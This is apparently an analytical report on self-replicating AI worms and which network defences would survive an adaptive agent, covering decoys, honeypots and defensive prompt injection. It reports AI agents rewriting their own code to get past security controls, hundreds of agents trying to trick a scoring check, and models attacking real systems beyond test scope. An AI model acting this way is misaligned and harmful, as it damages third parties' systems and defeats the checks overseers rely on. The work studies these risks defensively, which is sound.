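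Only 44% of individual attacks gave the worm administrator control. In two thirds of the failures, it had chosen a suitable technique but carried it out incorrectly. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different copy of itself. After a week, it still lacked control of almost a third of the network. Some hosts must have been much harder for it than others, because three independent attempts with a 44% success rate would give it an 82% chance of taking any given host.

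The network also suited the worm. Every host had at least one weakness and could connect to every other host, and none ran antivirus software. The harness included guidance on attack techniques and ready-made tools for installing copies. In the main trials, all the copies used a shared pool of processors that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

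In a report of 12 October 2026, Anthropic's researchers studied a worm that would spread through cheap household devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 set up a language model on all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and on seven in the other. But the researchers had deliberately left the devices open. GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on them, so it worked from a separate server and installed a much smaller model.

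None of the other open-weight models the researchers tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it, and no model small enough to fit on the devices could do the job reliably. The researchers expect that smaller models could do so by the end of 2026, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois cautioned that nobody had independently verified the work, as NDTV's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Devices* reports.

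### Changing code and dividing work

The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code, which none of the earlier worms could do, although the researchers had not told it to. Several times it did this after an attack or an attempt to copy itself had failed, and some of the changes got it past security controls on a machine. Because the worm could change its own code, Guan and colleagues could not rely on its logs, so they checked each host independently. They also put the controls that confined the experiment outside the machines the worm could take over. The worm's design did not depend on rewriting itself, so the trials do not show how much the changes helped it spread.

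Its copies also coordinated by following rules the researchers had written. Each copy reserved a host before attacking it so that no other copy would duplicate the work. Copies also shared any passwords they found. A worm without a language model could follow the same rules.

Copies may also be able to learn from earlier ones. When Anthropic gave new copies records of what earlier copies had done, their success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*. These figures are second-hand, and the experimenters, not the copies, passed on the records.

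### Events on real systems

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents set up this cooperation themselves, unlike the copies of the Toronto worm.

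The agents' judgement was much weaker than their coordination. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for ways to trick the scoring program. They assumed that it would check how they had reached an answer, and hundreds of agents worked on getting around that check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, understands that OpenAI had never put the check in place. METR's account is limited because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records.

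Anthropic's models also acted on false information about their test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no Internet access, but the test environment was connected to the Internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic says it later found a fourth incident, and that a subsequent search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

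If WannaCry's domain check was a sandbox test, the worm made an error similar to the Claude models' when it mistook real computers for test systems and quit. The Claude models could interpret far more information than WannaCry could, but their error led them to attack.

People directed most of the strategy in another real case, a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Guan and colleagues report that the attackers used Claude for 80 to 90% of the work and stepped in at four to six critical points in each campaign. All these cases were break-ins rather than worm outbreaks, so they are better evidence of agents' ability to attack and coordinate than of their ability to spread.

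### Delay, cost and the risk of detection

An agent's decisions take time. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of requests to its model for each target, whereas an early copy of Slammer sent about 4,000 probes a second.

| Program | Where it ran | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | Internet | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first |
| Code Red version 2, July 2001 | Internet | Doubled every 23 to 37 minutes |
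| Air and colleagues' chain | Four machines prepared for the test | One copy about every 54 minutes |
| Guan and colleagues' worm | 33-host test network | Half the network in about five days |
| Anthropic's hypothetical worm | Household devices | Days for each copy |

The chain looks almost as fast as Code Red, but it did not have to search for targets, and its time comes from a successful run. The Toronto worm grew roughly linearly at first, not exponentially like a scanning worm. Household devices would be slower still. Anthropic's researchers linked 15 television boxes to run one model and got 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), or roughly a thousand words an hour.

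On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. RFJ gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, which may refer to its fastest run. Guan and colleagues point out that a worm running on stolen processors would cost its author nothing for each new infection. The worm would still have to find those processors and wait for them to do the work.

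In a test without defenders, a failed attempt only delays an agent, but on a monitored network it could also reveal the agent. At a 44% success rate, a worm would fail about 29 times while taking control of 23 hosts. If each failure had a 10% chance of alerting someone (an invented figure), the worm would have only about a 5% chance of reaching 23 hosts unnoticed.

But many networks are not watched closely. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that put the median time to detect an intrusion at 10 days. The Toronto worm took over most of its test network in seven days.

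## Which defences an adaptive agent would defeat and which would remain

An adaptive agent would probably get past defences that worked only because a worm could not change its instructions, such as moving the website that Code Red attacked to a new address. But it would still need hosts it can break into, passwords that work and a computer that can run its model, and defenders can take those away. It also acts on what it reads, which gives defenders a new way to mislead it.

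### Verdicts on the old levers

In the table, "vanishes" means an agent would get past the lever with little effort, "weakens" means the lever would still slow or expose some copies, and "survives" means the agent's ability to reason would make little difference.

| Lever | What the worm could not notice or change | Against an adaptive agent | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain that made WannaCry quit | That the answer came from a defender's sinkhole | Vanishes, unless the harness has a similar rule | Moderate |
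| Reinfection that overloaded the Morris worm's hosts | How many copies a host ran, and that the load exposed them | Weakens | Low |
| Code Red's fixed target address | That the website had moved | Vanishes | High |
| Code Red's calendar | That the date rule was halting a worm that could still spread | Vanishes, unless the author wants the pause | Moderate |
| Code Red's fixed seed | That every copy was searching the same addresses | Vanishes, though copies may share other errors | Moderate |
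| NotPetya's marker file | That the file did not come from another copy | Weakens | Low |
| Rebooting to clear Slammer | That it had no code for surviving a restart | Survives in part | Low |

These verdicts are inferences, because neither the Toronto worm nor the chain of four machines met any of these obstacles. The verdict on the fixed target deserves the most confidence, because finding a website's new address takes one ordinary lookup, which even a worm following a fixed rule could do.

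The verdicts on WannaCry's domain check and Code Red's calendar are less certain because part of every agent is fixed logic. A stop rule in the harness can shut down a copy before the model can reason about the rule. If a worm's author repeated WannaCry's mistake in the harness, registering a domain could stop an AI worm too, at least until a person or a running copy changed the rule. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code, but nobody knows how reliably it would have removed a rule like this. Researchers can also add stop rules on purpose. Guan and colleagues built features into their worm to contain its spread, and they want kill switches to be a minimum requirement for such experiments.

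An agent could work out that an overloaded machine attracts attention and might still overload one, because the load depends on what all the copies do. Several copies could each see no activity on a host and start work on it at the same moment, as copies of the Morris worm did. The Toronto worm avoided duplicate attacks through a reservation rule that its designers wrote, so its trials do not show that reasoning alone would be enough to avoid them.

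Any overload would probably build slowly. In the invented Morris example, each copy made two successful infections an hour, and hosts without a working check averaged 30 copies after 1.7 hours. At one infection per copy per day, reaching that average would take 3.4 days (ln 30 divided by 1 per day). The load would also fall unevenly. In the Toronto design, copies on weak machines send their queries to a captured machine that runs the model, and Guan and colleagues note that a worm with only one such machine could stall while waiting for it.

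An infection marker protects a healthy host only if the worm treats it as proof that the host is already infected. An agent could check whether another copy was running, but relying on a simple shared sign is faster. The Toronto worm used reservations as such a sign, so in principle, defenders who could place false reservations might keep copies away from healthy hosts.

### What a restart would do to an agent

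Slammer ran only in memory, by its author's choice or omission, so its failure to survive a restart had little to do with reasoning. A restart interrupts an agent's harness and its access to a model. Whether the agent comes back depends on what remains on the disk and what the machine starts automatically. Restarting a machine that runs the model would also interrupt the copies of the agent that depend on it, although the Toronto worm could fall back on model servers it had set up earlier.

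Any kind of cleaning should work better against a slow worm. The Toronto worm spread at a fairly steady pace of roughly 3.3 new hosts a day, taking about five days to reach half of its 33 hosts. If owners had cleaned every infected host once a day on average, the number infected would have levelled off at about three. With weekly cleaning, it would have levelled off at about 23. Slammer, a much faster worm, would have kept 98% of its vulnerable hosts infected even if every owner had rebooted hourly.

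This estimate assumes that cleaning removes the whole agent and that the rate of spread stays the same. Guan and colleagues expect AI worms to spread faster as models and hardware improve, so the advantage may not last.

### Patching more than one weakness

Patching protects a host however well the attacker reasons, but only against the weakness that the patch removes. Guan and colleagues point out that this was enough against earlier worms because owners could patch every weakness a worm used. Their own worm also used default passwords and badly configured services, which owners have to correct themselves. It identified weaknesses of this general kind in 83% of attempts and known software flaws in 80%. Its success rates in exploiting them were 55% and 52%, respectively.

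An agent that can exploit several weaknesses can attack more hosts than a worm limited to one. Suppose each host starts with three unrelated weaknesses, and its owner has a 90% chance of having fixed each one. A worm that can use only one of them can attack 10% of hosts, while an agent that can use any of the three can attack 27% (1 − 0.9³). To bring that back to 10%, owners would have to fix each weakness about 97% of the time.

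Software makers have to supply patches, and owners have to install them and correct their own settings. Both may have less time, because Guan and colleagues think an AI worm could start using a weakness within hours of its publication. They recommend that organisations use AI tools to look for weaknesses in their own networks first, and that they automate checking patches.

### Filters and divided networks

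The filter that blocked Slammer worked because all the worm's packets used the same port number. An agent that plans a separate attack for each host would leave fewer shared features to filter on. The Toronto worm still left patterns that network monitors could look for, such as connections to unusual ports and the use of the same stolen passwords on one host after another. Guan and colleagues warn that these patterns reflect the limits of a prototype and that another AI worm might not leave them.

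Segmentation divides a network so that each machine can reach only the few others it needs, which can work even when defenders do not recognise the attack. Suppose a copy has a one in five chance of taking over each vulnerable host within its reach before someone removes it. If it can reach 32 such hosts, as on a network like the Toronto one, it produces about six new copies on average. If it can reach only four, it produces an average of 0.8, so the outbreak dies out.

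Administrators can divide a network in this way, but they must do it before the attack, and some machines have to stay widely reachable for the organisation to work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists segmentation among the measures that still break an adaptive worm's spread, along with patching, isolating hosts and revoking credentials. It cites the Toronto experiment, but that experiment used an undivided network with no active defences, so the case for segmentation depends more on reasoning about how worms spread than on a direct test.

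### Revoking stolen passwords

Some of the Toronto worm's attacks needed a password that it could find only on another captured machine. If the account's owner or an administrator changes that password, the server will refuse the old one, whatever the agent has worked out. Defenders have to know which passwords the agent has, or replace all that it might have, without locking out legitimate users.

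*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) measured the speed of such a response in a small cloud test. A client with a valid access key logged in to a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate use. The honeypot's alert caused a gateway to start refusing that client's requests about 0.3 seconds after the login began. All 100 requests from another client went through. The test was run only once, and the gateway could tell the two clients apart with certainty, which is often hard on a real network.

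### Cutting off computers, accounts and models

A company that runs a closed model can suspend the account behind an attack, but it has no such control over a worm that runs an open-weight model on captured machines. Guan and colleagues argue that even perfect controls by AI companies would not stop such a worm, and that shutting down any one machine would not stop it either, because each captured machine with a suitable processor can run the model for other copies of the worm.

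But machines that can run the model are scarcer than ordinary hosts. The Toronto network had five among its 33, and an administrator could protect those five first and watch them for unexplained work. If defenders cleared all five, copies elsewhere would have no model to use unless they could reach one outside the network. The main trials did not test this, because the researchers supplied the processors. In Anthropic's study of household devices, the directing model ran on a server that its owner or hosting company could have shut down.

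To use these measures, defenders need to know which model is attacking them. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that require an agent to enter information before it can get something useful. One service, for example, requires a written record of a change before it releases a password. Models write such records differently, and some enter their own name when a form requires it. The method identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Agents instructed to give a false name still left useful evidence in their writing. If the model is closed, defenders then know which company to contact.

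Suspending one account may not stop an adaptive agent. Scientific American describes 122 AISI test runs of seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, and some left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. Defenders would therefore have to look for accounts the agent had created as well as the one it was using.

Governments have more drastic options. Vermeer, in an exploratory paper for the US research organisation RAND, considers three responses to a rogue AI that has spread worldwide: shutting down the global Internet, disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and deploying specialised AI tools against it. He chose options the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice. Disconnection also cuts defenders off from fixes and advice, as it did during the Morris outbreak.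 In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US officials found they needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

### Decoys for agents that read

Older worms mostly ignored what their victims' systems contained. An agent reads files, web pages and error messages to decide what to do next, so a defender can influence it by changing what it reads.

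In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 fixed tricks, such as misleading files and planted passwords, on six models. On average, the tricks affected fewer than a fifth of an agent's steps. The researchers then built a decoy that grows as the agent explores it. When the agent requests a file that does not exist, a language model writes a plausible one, and a second program keeps it consistent with everything the agent has already found. Across 15 web applications and four attacking models, the agents directed 49.9% of their actions at this decoy. No agent broke into a real application in three tries at each.

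In those tests, the agent could still reach the weakness in the real application, so the defence worked only while the agent preferred the decoy. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a similar defence that placed decoy pages alongside the real weakness and had a much smaller effect.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, removed the choice. Their defence works as follows:

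1. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's code and plans fake pages, fake passwords and hints that lead to them.
2. A router, which follows fixed rules, watches each visitor. Using a fake password, opening a fake page or sending an attack to a part of the application that the plan marks as risky identifies the visitor as an attacker.
3. From then on, the router sends everything from that visitor to an isolated copy of the application.

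The White House escaped Code Red by moving its website. Here the defenders move the attacker instead, ideally without its noticing.

Roh and colleagues tested this against Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX, an attack program that real intruders were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. Ghifiardi's main test used a much smaller model and a web service that leaked a working key. He compared removing the leak with replacing the leaked key with a fake one that raised an alarm when used.

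| Experiment | Attacker | Successful attacks without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roh and colleagues, tasks used in designing the defence | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues, same tasks | ARTEX | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues, new tasks | ARTEX | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| *AgentTrap* | Eight agents | 95.8% | 79.2% |
| Ghifiardi, leak removed | Small open-weight model | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
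| Ghifiardi, leaked key replaced by a fake | Small open-weight model | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Of the 40 runs in which ARTEX first recorded a 0% success rate, nine were missing or invalid. If we count only valid runs on tasks that ARTEX had completed without the defence, its true success rate could still be as high as 11.6%.

The router usually identified ARTEX within half a minute, after five or six requests. ARTEX's attacks still worked in 26 of 60 defended tasks, but on the copy, compared with 35 successes in 60 tasks without the defence. One run per task is too few to tell whether the decoys also made breaking in harder. Across two versions of the defence, ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, which would have given its operator false information. In 20 of those 30, it had not broken into anything. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

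These results do not prove that deception itself prevents attacks. In Ghifiardi's comparison, removing the leak stopped every attack. The fake key prevented no further attacks, but it let the gateway identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. Roh and colleagues did not compare their copy of the application with simply blocking each visitor that set off the router. Blocking might have protected the real application just as well, although the attacker would then have known it had been caught.

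A decoy's location also matters. In an earlier trial by Ghifiardi, an agent ignored all the decoys, took a real key from a page that leaked it and downloaded the protected records in six requests. It had no reason to look at anything else. The later fake key worked because it was where the agent was already looking.

A worm would be harder for Roh and colleagues' router to handle than the single attacker they tested. In their tests, the router could attribute every request to the right visitor. Each host a worm infected would look like a new visitor, and the router would have to identify it from scratch.

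Decoys can also catch the wrong agent. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the planted one, and the gateway cut it off. People seldom have a reason to touch a decoy, so an alarm from one has been good evidence of an intruder. That evidence weakens as more ordinary users send AI agents to do their work. Ghifiardi recommends limited, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block his gateway imposed.

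### Misleading text aimed at the agent

A defender can go further and plant text that an agent may take for an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, placed such text in the replies of decoy services and reported that it was more than 95% effective against the automated attackers of the time. One form led the attacking model to disrupt its own work, and another led it to compromise the machine it was running on.

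The second form would defend poorly against a worm, because most of the attacking machines in an outbreak belong to earlier victims. The 95% figure is also probably out of date. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues write that developers increasingly train models to resist injected text, which is one reason their newer decoys do not depend on injection.

### Whether agents will learn to avoid decoys

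The tests so far may overstate how well decoys work, because few of the attackers knew what to look for. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that a fixed script may keep attacking a decoy once it has started, whereas an agent can decide that the host is not worth the effort.

In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) measured how often agents recognise honeypots, using three models, 11 network arrangements and 1,544 reports. Without special guidance, the agents correctly identified 19% of honeypots. When the prompt explained the known signs of a honeypot, they identified 97%, and they mistook a real service for one in only 0.7% of cases. Both groups of agents had nearly the same evidence, so changing the prompt was enough to make them interpret it correctly.

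Suppose a network has 33 real hosts and 11 decoys, and an agent attacks hosts in random order but skips any decoy it recognises. Its chance of attacking ten real hosts before it attacks a decoy is about 7% if it recognises 19% of decoys, and about 91% if it recognises 97%.

But the agents in *Rouxii* had to probe a honeypot before they could recognise it. That probe may alert a defender who treats any contact with a decoy as an alarm, even if the agent then leaves. Recognising decoys therefore helps an agent more against those meant to keep it busy than against those that only have to detect it.

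*Rouxii* also tested widely used honeypots whose telltale signs researchers had already published. Roh and colleagues generated new decoys for each application, so an agent could not rely on the same signs every time. They told both attackers to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and check them, and the defence still worked. However, they did not give the attackers a procedure for detecting deception, and they say attackers that expect deception still need testing.

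An agent can recognise a trap and still fall for it. Roh and colleagues cite questionnaire research in which models still acted on traps they had correctly identified. In five runs, ARTEX similarly called one item a decoy but reported another planted item as genuine. Models may stop making this error as they improve, since Claude Opus 4.8 did not make it.

Suspecting that decoys are present may slow an attacker. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment with 130 professional security testers, in which those who had heard that there might be decoys made less progress, even when they could not identify the decoys. It is unclear whether this applies to agents. The low rate of false alarms in *Rouxii* suggests that a well-informed agent would rarely avoid real hosts out of caution.

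The objection is therefore strong against standard honeypots and planted instructions, but weaker against alarms and decoys made for one application. Defenders would have to keep changing their decoys against an adaptive agent, whereas the same directory named sh would have stopped the Morris worm's copies every time, because they had no author to change them.

### Errors that copies share

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they may make the same mistakes, and a decoy that fools one copy is likely to fool others. This could give defenders an advantage like the one they had against the first version of Code Red, whose copies all searched the same addresses.

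*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents got the same forecasting questions wrong. A correlation of 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated, and 1 would mean that they always failed together. For agents running the same model it was 0.68. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent agents:

equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

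Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The group of ten was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent.

Correlated errors help a defender because they make repeated attempts less likely to succeed. Suppose each copy has a 30% chance of recognising a decoy. If ten copies err independently, the chance that at least one recognises it is 97%. With a correlation of 0.68, the chance falls to about 50% under the beta-binomial, a common statistical model of linked trials. But if one copy does recognise the decoy, most of the others probably will too.

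Forecasting is a different task from breaking into computers, and the Toronto trials suggest that copies do not always fail together. Later copies sometimes took over hosts that had resisted earlier ones, because the model did not produce the same plan each time. The hosts that no copy took over during the week may have been those where the model's errors were most consistent, or they may just have been harder to attack. Agents may also share an error because they communicate. Hundreds of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to get around a check that apparently did not exist, and the mistake could have spread from a few of them through the messages they exchanged.

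An attacker who mixed several models would make the agents' errors more independent, but the errors would still be correlated. In the forecasting study, agents running different models had an error correlation of 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

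Defenders who rely on AI have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if similar models write a program, guard it and test it, a flaw that one of them misses is likely to escape the others. It cites research in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. An organisation that uses a single model to find its weaknesses could therefore overlook the same ones each time.
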